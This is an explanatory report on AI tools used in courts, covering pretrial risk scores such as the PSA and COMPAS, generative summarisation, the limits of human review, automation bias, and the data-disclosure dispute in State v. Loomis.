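# Human oversight and data transparency for AI systems used in courts

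## What AI systems do in courts and who is supposed to check them

Courts use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that clerks, translators, probation officers and judges have traditionally done. Some systems estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence. Others search case files, summarise them, draft rulings or transcribe speech. Almost every rule requires a person to approve or make the decision, known as having a human in the loop, and relies on that person to catch the system's mistakes. Whether anyone can catch them depends in part on data transparency, which is whether judges, parties or auditors can see the past cases or texts developers used to build the system (its training data), the facts staff entered about the current case (the input data), and records of how the system performs.

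The Council of Europe keeps a public catalogue of these tools through its commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), adopted in June, counts 176 tools, of which 51 were added in 2025. Of those 51, 33 are classed as decision support, which covers systems that assist or automate a stage of decision-making, for instance by summarising texts or calculating scales for sentences and compensation. Many tools are in two categories. The total is rough because national correspondents supply most of the entries, some countries list the modules of one system separately, and pilots are counted alongside systems in daily use. It also cannot include "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of commercial tools by judges and court staff.

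CEPEJ had received no reports of fully automated decision-making without human supervision, but the catalogue does not record how closely humans supervise the tools. Countries also do not systematically collect and analyse data on how the tools affect court work. AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but CEPEJ found no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

### The main uses

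A risk assessment tool is a formula that turns facts about a person into an estimated chance of reoffending or missing court. The most widely used pretrial tool in the United States is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which hundreds of localities use when deciding whether to release someone and on what conditions. Later in a case, probation services use similar formulas, such as OxRec in the Netherlands.

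Some AI tools search, summarise or draft legal documents. Spain's justice ministry provides a search tool that finds each reference to legislation in a document and links it to the official gazette. India's National Informatics Centre has built a summarisation tool called AI Saransh, but DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab (2026), two Indian research organisations that studied AI in the country's courts, found little information on whether anyone uses tools of this kind. In Bulgaria, developers trained a model on anonymised decisions that judges had selected, and it generates draft judicial acts from binding case law.

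Transcription and translation are the most visible uses of AI in Indian courts. In October 2025 the Kerala High Court directed all courts in the state to record witness depositions with a transcription tool, Adalat AI. India's Supreme Court has its own translation software, SUVAS, and High Courts engage retired judges and legal experts to vet machine translations of judgments. The Supreme Court uses a transcription service called TERES with human validation, but courts in Karnataka use the same service without it.

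Anonymisation tools prepare judgments for publication. A Spanish one replaces names, places and identification numbers with hyphens and lets the user go through each instance it found. Case allocation covers registering, ranking and routing cases. Spain's LexNET, the platform lawyers use to file documents, now scans each document, extracts the names in it and fills in the form fields that determine where the filing goes. Lawyers used to select those fields one by one.

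Litigants can see only some of the ways a court uses AI. A witness notices live transcription, but a party may never learn that a judge read a machine-generated summary of the pleadings. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab point out that a party cannot challenge an output they do not know about.

### A fixed formula and a text generator

The PSA adds up points for facts about a defendant. Its developers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 US jurisdictions, dated 2001 to 2011, and could use about half of them. They measured how strongly each fact went with each outcome and rounded the results into points, according to a factsheet compiled by students and researchers at Stanford Law School (2019). *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that helps jurisdictions run the tool, lists nine factors that carry points, such as age at arrest, prior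 convictions and missed hearings. The totals convert to a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

This is AI only in a loose sense, though official definitions often include simple rule-based algorithms. The fixed formula matters for oversight because the same nine answers always give the same scores. The points are also public, so a defence lawyer can redo the calculation by hand.

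Generative AI writes text in reply to a prompt, and a user cannot check that text by redoing a calculation. CEPEJ notes, in discussing translation, that such AI selects words by probability rather than by meaning or truth. It can therefore hallucinate, which means presenting a false statement, quotation or citation as real. Checking a summary requires going back to the documents, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Many court products also add only a thin layer of software to commercial models whose makers do not disclose the training process or the main design choices.

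### From the police record to the ruling

The PSA is the easier case to follow because its documentation describes each step. Suppose police arrest a man and book him into jail in Pennington County, South Dakota. Booking or pretrial staff then look him up in state and national criminal records and answer the nine questions, according to *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025). At this step, staff can see the underlying records, which few others can consult directly. APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* notes that typically only law enforcement agencies have access to criminal history databases, though state law may give others access.

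Answering the questions takes judgment. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells staff what to do when the jail's system and the national database give birth dates ten years apart, or when an out-of-state record shows a conviction without saying whether it was a felony. Staff count such a conviction as a misdemeanour unless it would undoubtedly have been a felony locally. They may base the score only on administrative records, not on anything the man says about himself, so he cannot correct a wrong record at this stage by explaining the error.

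A single scoring error can raise a defendant's score. Under *PSA Scoring Grids*, published by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, a man with one old conviction, no pending charge and no missed hearings has 1 point out of a possible 7 on the missed-court scale. Suppose his record shows that he missed one hearing last year, on a day when he was in another county's jail. The manual excludes such cases, but if the staff member overlooks the jail stay and counts the hearing, his score on that scale rises from 1 to 3, and his score on the new-arrest scale rises by 1.

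Software then calculates the score, because the tool's rules forbid staff to do it by hand. In some places the software also takes answers directly from databases. Technical staff can test the program, and anyone who has the nine answers can check the addition, but neither check would reveal the jail stay.

The output is a pretrial report. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires it to show the result for each of the nine factors as well as the three scores. The judge receives it, and in most jurisdictions the prosecutor and the defence can see it too. Montana Courts promise it to all three at least two hours before the hearing. The defence lawyer has the best chance of finding the error, because the report lists a recent missed hearing and the client knows where he was that day. However, the lawyer may have only two hours to get proof from another county's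 jail.

Judges usually see more than the score. APPR lists the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence, the criminal history, the arresting officer's report and the arguments of both sides. But Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*, written when the state was introducing the tool, explains that judges making the first custody decision had until then seen only the police account of the arrest. A judge can depart from what the report suggests, which is called an override, but a judge who reads "one missed hearing" in the report has no particular reason to doubt it.

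An appeal is the last check. Appeal courts generally work from the lower court's record, so they treat an incorrect entry as undisputed if nobody challenged it at the hearing. If someone does find the mistake, APPR advises correcting the record and sending the parties a new report.

Generative AI can influence a ruling more directly and less visibly. A judge may enter the whole case file into the system, and the parties may never see the output. Some errors still surface on appeal. Lawyers in Bengaluru were able to expose two non-existent precedents because the ruling named them. But if an AI-generated summary leaves out a witness, the ruling contains no citation that lawyers could check to discover the omission.

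### Four sources of error

The jail stay is an example of wrong case data, which automation does little about. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* says that automation removes mistakes in the addition but "will not ensure that court or criminal history data are interpreted correctly". Yet when Prince William County in Virginia introduced the PSA, its press release described the automated system as having "no room for human error", according to WTOP's *‘No room for human error’* (2024). To find errors of interpretation, a second person has to go back to the records and score the case again.

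An implementation error occurs when the facts are right but the software computes something other than the intended formula. APPR requires jurisdictions that write their own PSA software to run 200 test scenarios before they use it, and it warns that a badly built link to a database can feed in wrong answers. Unlike a misread entry, which harms one defendant, a programming mistake can affect everyone whose case meets the same condition, and each report will look normal.

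A tool can also run as designed on accurate facts and still predict badly because its training data came from other people, places or years. The PSA's developers, for example, could learn only from defendants whom courts had released. Detecting a poor fit requires validation, which means comparing the tool's predictions with what happened in the population where the court uses it, because a single case file can't reveal the problem.

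Validation studies usually report the AUC (area under the curve). For a reoffending score, this is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The same measure works for missed hearings. If two released defendants who missed court scored 5 and 3, and two who appeared scored 4 and 2, the person who missed court has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of a person who missed court with one who appeared, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Zottola and colleagues use bands common in the field, which rate anything below 0.55 as poor, 0.55 to 0.63 as fair, 0.64 to 0.70 as good and 0.71 or more as excellent. This standard is modest, since a "good" tool with an AUC of 0.64 still gets more than a third of such pairs wrong, if ties count as half.

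The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. Calibration is the match between predicted chances and observed frequencies. If a score means a 30% chance of missing court, about 30 of every 100 people who receive it should miss court. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every predicted chance would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged, but it would make a well-calibrated tool badly calibrated. Giving everyone the average chance would make the tool calibrated overall, but its AUC would be 0.5.

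Data from Pennington County illustrate both measures. The table compares the failure rates in the PSA's development data, as Stanford Law School lists them, with the rates calculated from the local study's 4,570 cases.

| PSA score | Missed court, development data | Missed court, Pennington | New arrest, development data | New arrest, Pennington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33% | 10% | 14% |
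| 2 | 15% | 31% | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 4 | 31% | 36% | 30% | 39% |
| 5 | 35% | 43% | 48% | 49% |
| 6 | 40% | 41% | 55% | 50% |

The new-arrest score performed tolerably, with a fair AUC. The missed-court score performed badly. Its AUC was poor, and a judge who took a score of 1 to mean a one-in-ten risk would have been wrong by a factor of three. The score still ranked white defendants in the right order, but among Native American defendants, who made up 63% of the sample, those with the lowest score missed court more often (57% of cases) than those with the highest (40%). Zottola and colleagues advised the county to stop using the missed-court score to set release conditions.

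Unsuitable training data may not be the whole explanation. The county's system let staff record either a missed hearing or a new arrest for each case, but not both, so a defendant who was rearrested and then missed a hearing seems to have counted as never missing court. That would make high-scoring defendants look more likely to attend court than they were. At least a dozen earlier validations elsewhere had rated the PSA's scores fair or better overall, so good results in other places don't remove the need to test a tool locally.

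The remaining source of error is that judges can misread the scores. In the development data, 11.1% of defendants with the highest violence score went on to new violent criminal activity. The score itself shows the judge only whether a violence flag is present, not this percentage, and a judge can easily take "violence flag: yes" to mean that the person will probably hurt someone. APPR lists overinterpretation of the flag among the known threats to proper use. It also recommends that reports state the likelihood of success instead of failure. Based on the development data, a score of 6 for missed court would then be reported as a 60% chance that the defendant turns up.

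## Why a human reviewer can miss an AI error

A judge's authority to override a score is of little use if the judge has no sign that the score is wrong. This can happen when staff count a missed hearing but overlook the jail stay that explains it. Researchers have studied the general problem for decades, mostly in factories and cockpits. Their work helps explain which errors a reviewer could catch and why reviewers still miss some of them.

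### What the judge knows and the tool does not

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, compares the information that judges and tools work from. A tool predicts an outcome (Y), such as whether a defendant misses court, from recorded facts (X), such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge can also use facts about the case that the tool has no record of (U), such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo. Noise also affects the judge's prediction. It consists of cues that stand out but have little or no bearing on the outcome, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness.

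The main case for human review is that a judge may have relevant information that the tool lacks. Suppose a tool gives a woman a high missed-court score because she missed two hearings last year, and her lawyer explains that she had no transport then and now lives across the road from the court. The tool has no field for that, but the judge can take it into account. However, noise in judges' decisions can lead them to reject a score that was right. Judges can also give too much weight to a prominent fact that the tool already has. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose bail study the review summarises, found that judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor, and treated low-risk defendants as high-risk when the charge was more serious.

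Errors in X are the hardest to notice because the judge and the tool both rely on X. If the judge in the jail-stay example checks the score against the criminal history, the two will match, because staff found the missed hearing in that history. This match is weaker evidence than it appears. A judge and a tool that each erred in 10% of cases for unrelated reasons would both be wrong in only 1% of cases, but if they relied on the same record and it was wrong in 10% of cases, they could both be wrong in the full 10%. The judge can discover the mistake only if something in U conflicts with the record, for example if the defence lawyer mentions the jail stay.

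A judge can spot some errors in the courtroom, such as a report that gives a defendant's age as 22 when the man in the dock is about 50. But no single hearing could show a judge in Pennington County how poorly the missed-court score fitted local defendants. Years of hearings might not help much either, because a court learns whether a defendant would return only if it releases them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss this as a difficulty for researchers, who call it the selective label problem, but it also limits what judges can learn from experience.

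With generative AI, the judge may have less information than the system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review only risk assessment, but their distinction also applies to a summary of a case file. The judge may have read only the summary of a file that the system processed in full, and so may not notice what the summary omits.

### When review adds errors

Reviewers sometimes turn a right output into a wrong decision, so it isn't enough to count the errors they catch. Let e be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Assume that the decision has only two possible results, such as release or detention. Overturning a wrong output then always gives the right result, and overturning a right output always gives the wrong one. The errors that remain after review are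 the wrong outputs the reviewer missed, e(1 − d), plus the right outputs the reviewer spoiled, (1 − e)f:

e′ = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases, an AI system gives 100 wrong outputs and 900 right ones, an error rate of 10%. A reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong outputs leaves 60 in place. If the same reviewer overturns 5% of the right outputs, that adds 45 new errors, for a total of 105, or 10.5%, which is slightly worse than no review. If the reviewer overturns only 1% of the right outputs, that adds 9 new errors, and the total falls to 69, or 6.9%.

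Whether a given reviewer helps also depends on how good the system is. The table keeps d at 40% and varies the other two quantities.

| Error rate before review | After review, f = 5% | After review, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 21.5% | 18.7% |

Review reduces errors only when the reviewer objects to more wrong outputs than right ones. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to object to a wrong output as to a right one. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely.

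The formula also shows why an override rate alone cannot establish that review works. The reviewer who catches 40% of wrong outputs and overturns 5% of right ones departs from the system in 8.5% of cases and leaves an error rate of 10.5%. Someone who caught 85% of wrong outputs and never overturned a right one would have the same override rate but leave an error rate of only 1.5%. A low d also does not prove that the reviewer was careless. If half of all wrong outputs come from faulty records that the reviewer has no way to question, a person who catches 80% of the rest still catches only 40% overall.

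The assumption of two possible results is a strong one, because a judge who rejects a suggested bail amount or a draft paragraph can replace it with something that is also wrong. If only half the corrections in the first example were right, the error rate after review would be 12.5%. The formula also treats a needless detention and a mistaken release as equally bad, although judges differ over which they would rather risk. For a risk score, someone also has to define "wrong", because a defendant with a 30% risk of missing court does not disprove the score by turning up. One workable definition is that a score is wrong if it differs from the one accurate facts would have produced.

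### Spotting errors and being willing to object

A reviewer who objects more often will catch more of an AI system's errors, but will also object to more correct outputs. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory, which deals with judgments from uncertain evidence. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

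In the standard model, each output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who objects when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the levels overlap, so some wrong outputs look fine and some right ones look odd. Lowering the threshold raises both d and f. To catch more errors without objecting to more right outputs, the reviewer needs greater sensitivity.

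In the earlier example, suppose that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs. For a reviewer with d at 40% and f at 5%, the averages of the two curves are about 1.4 standard deviations apart, and this distance measures the reviewer's sensitivity. If a court urges this reviewer to be more sceptical and d rises to 71%, f rises to 20% and the error rate after review doubles to about 21%. If the reviewer instead becomes more cautious about rejecting outputs and f falls to 1%, d falls to about 17% and the error rate is about 9%. No other threshold gives a noticeably lower error rate. Reaching 6.9% requires a reviewer who is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

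A general warning that a tool may be inaccurate is a weak safeguard because it may make a judge more suspicious of every score without helping them find the wrong ones. Better information about the individual case, or a better presentation of it, can help them do so. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the design of what they saw during the task significantly affected how well they detected errors.

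To identify unfair outputs, a reviewer must first choose a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues point out. One standard requires that, among people the tool predicts will reoffend, the same proportion in every group actually do. Another requires equal rates of true and false positives across groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a tool generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Two reviewers with different standards could therefore disagree about which tool is unfair, even if neither has missed anything.

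### Automation bias and anchoring

Even when evidence of an error is available, a reviewer may not look for it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. A judge might skip the details of an old assault because the report shows no violence flag. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. A judge might accept a high score even though a jail log in the file explains the missed hearing. Studies have found that the bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system.

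Reviewers likely miss AI errors because busy people do less independent work when they have a ready answer. Judges took such shortcuts long before they had software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail hearings in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later bail experiment, a simple two-factor rule best fit the decisions of about three quarters of the participants. A machine's recommendation could plausibly take the place of the prosecutor's, though neither study tested that.

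Anchoring is the tendency for the first number a person sees to influence their later judgment. Unlike automation bias, it can affect someone who checks everything. Suppose a judge would have chosen an 18-month sentence, but software suggests 36. The judge reads the whole file, decides that 36 is too long and settles on 27. The judge has overridden the software, but its suggestion has still added nine months to the sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found anchoring in jurors and professional judges. They also cite Bushway and colleagues (2012), who used calculation errors in sentencing guidelines to study real sentences and found evidence consistent with the same effect.

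A risk score can also lead a judge to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations. Green cites studies that found this effect among judges, law students and laypeople making simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions. People often don't recognise the effect, so a judge who sincerely says that a score made no difference may be mistaken.

### Supervising a system that is usually right

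In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can make the remaining human work harder. She wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that companies install an automatic system because it can do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. She called this "an impossible task" because, if human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis the operator should reject the computer's.

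One practical problem is keeping the reviewer's attention. Even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. A judge who has read 200 pretrial reports without finding a mistake similarly has little reason to expect one in the next. Bainbridge doubted that requiring operators to keep a log would hold their attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In the same way, a judge who has questioned nothing in a report can still sign a statement that they considered it.

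The skills needed to catch errors also fade. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. Similarly, in court, years of reading whole files can help a judge notice a gap in an AI-generated summary. A judge who has always worked from summaries may not develop that ability.

Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. A judge who reads the whole file and then checks a summary of it is in much the same position.

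Her argument is strongest where people can fully specify the rules and the computer has all the relevant information. Adding up the points of the PSA meets both conditions, and having a judge second-guess the arithmetic has no benefit. A release decision does not meet them, because the judge may know things that the tool cannot use. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, criticises her field for treating variation in human performance as a liability and argues that it is an indispensable asset. In court, though, the freedom that lets a judge respond to an unusual fact also makes decisions noisier. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the values of d and f, which can't be derived from theory.

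### The conditions for catching an error

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) tried to turn these general problems into a list that an organisation can check, drawing on a seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They set three conditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on it, the reviewer then needs authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances.

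A judge could fail to account for the jail stay at any of these points. The report may list only "one missed hearing" and leave out the jail stay. If the other county's jail log is on page 40 of an attachment, the judge may not notice it. A judge who does notice it may not know that the PSA's scoring manual excludes hearings missed for that reason. And if the hearing starts in two hours and the other jail has not confirmed the dates, a judge who understands the problem may still have no proof to act on.

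Data transparency mainly helps with the first condition, availability. Gaube and colleagues warn that neither transparency nor explanations guarantee understanding. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. These findings give good reason to doubt that showing judges explanations will improve review. They don't justify withholding source records, because a jail log gives the defence independent evidence about the case, which an account of how the model works does not.

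Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two people who were both formally in charge of oversight. In courts, where more people are involved, pretrial staff may expect the lawyers to catch mistakes in a report, while the judge may assume that staff have already verified it. The framework is largely untested. Gaube and colleagues also applied it to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found it useful for clarifying who does what, but they did not measure whether it reduces errors.

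### Green's case against oversight policies

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials keep discretion, and some demand that oversight be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches can do harm, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments want to use algorithms that may be too error-prone, biased or inflexible to decide alone.
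2. Oversight policies allow this on the condition that a person reviews or makes the decision.
3. The condition protects the people affected only if reviewers can reliably correct the algorithm.
4. Most research indicates that they cannot, because people follow wrong advice and also tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases.
5. The policies therefore make flawed tools seem safe without making them safe.

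He concludes that before agencies use an algorithm, they should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval.

Most of the dispute is about whether reviewers can correct algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk assessment tools, and they cite a study in which the influence of a tool's recommendations declined over time. This counts against the idea that judges accept scores automatically, but it does not show that they catch errors. Frequent overrides are compatible with a low d and a high f. Green interprets the evidence from US courts as showing that judges often depart from the tools, typically to detain people whom the tool would have released. The evidence for the more reassuring view also covers only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States, and no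 generative AI.

Reviewers sometimes catch AI errors. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also cites cases in which operators identified a system's mistakes, but reports that measures such as training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. Green accepts that better design could help, for example by asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. His fourth premise is therefore more convincing as a description of typical arrangements than as a permanent limit on what people can do.

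Critics of Green could also object that the tool should be compared with whatever would replace it. In the invented example, review raised the error rate from 10% to 10.5%, which looks pointless if the alternative is the system alone. But if judges without the system would be wrong in 20% of cases, using the system with review nearly halves their errors. Green's proposal partly meets this objection, because he would allow algorithms that demonstrably improve human decisions. He also accepts that decisions involving ethics and context call for human judgment, which is a reason to keep a judge even where the judge adds some errors.

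He also argues that if a tool violates rights or entrenches inequality, correcting its errors perfectly would only make it harder to oppose. No study of how well people review could settle this, because the disagreement is about whether the tool's purpose is just.

Green's main example from the courts is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a commercial risk assessment tool called COMPAS at sentencing. The court required a written list of concerns about the tool and held that scores may inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a tool that may not change any sentences cannot improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use it.

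The objection is stronger against the reasoning in the individual case than against the general rule. The rule that a score may "inform but not determine" a sentence is at least coherent, because a score could tip a close decision without being enough to justify the sentence alone. But a court that defends using a score by finding that it had no effect is no longer arguing that the score was useful. That finding is also hard to verify, because people often do not recognise how an algorithm has influenced them.

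### Who takes the blame

Green adds that oversight policies move responsibility from the leaders and vendors who chose a system to the person who operates it. He cites the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the people who had used the system, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green grants that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he objects that disciplining them drew attention away from the decision to buy the system.

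Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. According to a column in The Observer, her cases include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots and the safety driver in an Uber car.

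The comparison fits some people in a court better than others. A judge can legally reject any score or draft and must decide independently, so it is often fair to hold the judge responsible for an unchecked citation. It is less fair when the mistake was in a database the judge could not access. Pretrial staff are closer to Elish's operators because they answer the questions under rules they did not write, using records and software that others maintain. If a court blames an employee's carelessness for a wrong score that came from a faulty database link, the link will keep producing wrong scores for other defendants.

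## Whether the data can be inspected, and how accurate it is

Someone has to be able to examine the system to show that a wrong score came from a faulty database link and not from a careless employee. A defendant who thinks his score is too high needs the same access. That access varies widely, because a court or vendor can disclose one part of a system and withhold the rest.

### Five things that can be open or closed

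Disclosure disputes involve five different things:

- the training data
- the inputs in the defendant's own case
- the formula, including the weight of each fact
- the running code, which may depart from the formula on paper
- performance records

Different disclosures expose different mistakes in a risk score. A defendant who can see his inputs can point out that he was in jail on the day of a hearing he is recorded as missing. If he also has the formula, he can work out how much the mistake raised his score. He can also test the software without seeing its code, because if he correctly calculates a 3 from the listed inputs and the report prints 4, the program has an implementation error. Only performance records can show whether a 4 means much in his county, and the training data may help explain a poor result.

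A public formula is therefore not enough. The PSA's points are public, as is the formula of OxRec, the Dutch probation tool, but the PSA's points alone could not have revealed the problem in Pennington County. Researchers can still validate a tool whose formula is secret, because they need only its scores and the later outcomes.

The table compares the PSA, COMPAS as it stood when a Wisconsin defendant challenged it, and a typical court product built on a commercial language model.

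| | PSA | COMPAS in Wisconsin, 2016 | Commercial language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Described in outline | Described as a national sample | Usually undisclosed |
| Inputs | Report lists all nine results | Report lists 21 questions and answers | User knows them, parties may not |
| Formula | Public | Weights secret | Nothing a person could work through by hand |
| Running code | Local technical staff can test it | Proprietary | Proprietary |
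| Performance records | Published studies for some places | Studies from other states only | Courts rarely collect them |

Undisclosed training data make a language model harder to test. If a court tests a summarisation tool on 200 published judgments, the model's developers may have already trained it on those judgments and on articles about them. The tool could then do better in the test than on a confidential file it has never processed. The court cannot rule this out without knowing the training texts. It can avoid this problem by testing the tool on files that were never public, but it would then have to protect the people named in them.

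### What Loomis could check

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A corrections agent then wrote a background report for the judge and attached a COMPAS assessment. The assessment consisted mainly of three bars showing his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of 1 to 10, and he scored high on all three.

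The agent warned in the report that risk scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer on appeal, Michael Rosenberg (2015), objected that Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighted each factor or calculated a score. The defence also did not know exactly how the program used gender. David Thompson, a psychologist who testified for Loomis, said the judge could not tell whether the people Loomis was compared with came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

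Accounts also differed on which facts counted. Thompson testified that the bars for general and violent reoffending depended only on age at first offence, current age and criminal history. Northpointe's guide for practitioners described scores based largely on criminal history, with limited use of facts such as criminal associates and substance abuse. Without the formula, the defence could not establish which account was right.

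Rosenberg relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case about a death sentence. The trial judge had used a confidential part of a background report. The US Supreme Court's lead opinion concluded that this denied the defendant due process because he had no chance to deny or explain the information. A Wisconsin appeal court later applied the same reasoning to sentences other than death. Rosenberg argued that COMPAS was like a report whose recommendation the defendant may read while the findings behind it stay hidden.

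The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed by a vote of 7–0. Justice Bradley's opinion for the court, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), gave three main reasons. Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers attached to it, which recorded, for example, 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He was also free to argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. However, the Wisconsin State Public Defender pointed out in *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) that the tool's developer had said he did not design it for sentencing.

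The first reason addresses the complaint in *Gardner*, where the judge had information the defendant did not. The judge in Loomis's case could not see the formula either, but that did not make the score any easier to check.

The second reason covers only the inputs. If the form had listed 12 arrests when the true number was 9, Loomis could have proved the mistake from police records, but not how it affected his score. The program might treat everyone with more than five arrests alike, in which case the mistake was harmless, or it might add to the score for each arrest. A judge who learns of such an error can order a new assessment or disregard the old one, but cannot correct the score in the courtroom. A judge could correct a PSA score there because the PSA's points are public.

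Secrecy also caused a problem over gender. Wisconsin law forbids judges to sentence people on the basis of gender, and a defendant who claims this happened must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The state did not seem to dispute that COMPAS used different scales for men and women, but it expected Loomis to explain what difference that made. Rosenberg writes that the intermediate appeal court, which had referred the case to a higher court, found this position hard to understand because Loomis had no access to the scales.

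### The warnings the court required

The court did not order Northpointe to disclose anything. Instead it required every background report containing a COMPAS assessment to give the judge four cautions about accuracy:

- The company has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how the tool weighs factors and determines scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
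- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- Users must constantly monitor such tools and adjust them as populations change.

Bradley expected the cautions to help judges assess a score's accuracy and decide how much weight to give it. But the text is the same for every defendant, so it can't tell a judge how accurate a particular score is. The second caution describes a gap the state could have filled. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and four years later it still had no completed local validation.

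In a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson added that a judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. An appeal court can then review the judge's reasoning, but not the tool's calculation. Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the secrecy of COMPAS violated due process, but the Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

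### The trade-secret argument

Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret. Secrecy protects a vendor commercially because a scoring formula may be little more than a list of weights, and a competitor who saw the list could sell the same product without paying for the research. A vendor could also argue that people would change their interview answers if they knew which ones raised their score. That concern has some merit for questions about friends or drug use, but a defendant's answers cannot change a recorded conviction.

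Rosenberg replied that nobody can objectively test a method that its owner keeps secret. He argued that COMPAS would probably fail Wisconsin's standard for expert evidence at trial, where judges consider whether a method is testable, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. The court did not have to decide this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so a score can contribute to a prison sentence even if it would be inadmissible at trial.

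A judge could also let a defence expert examine a secret formula under a confidentiality order, which would address the company's worry about competitors. The PSA's wide use shows that a tool can be widely adopted when its scoring is public, although a charitable foundation paid for its development, so it is weaker evidence about what a company could afford to do. Researchers have also published short rules that predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which makes it harder to argue that courts must accept secrecy to get accuracy.

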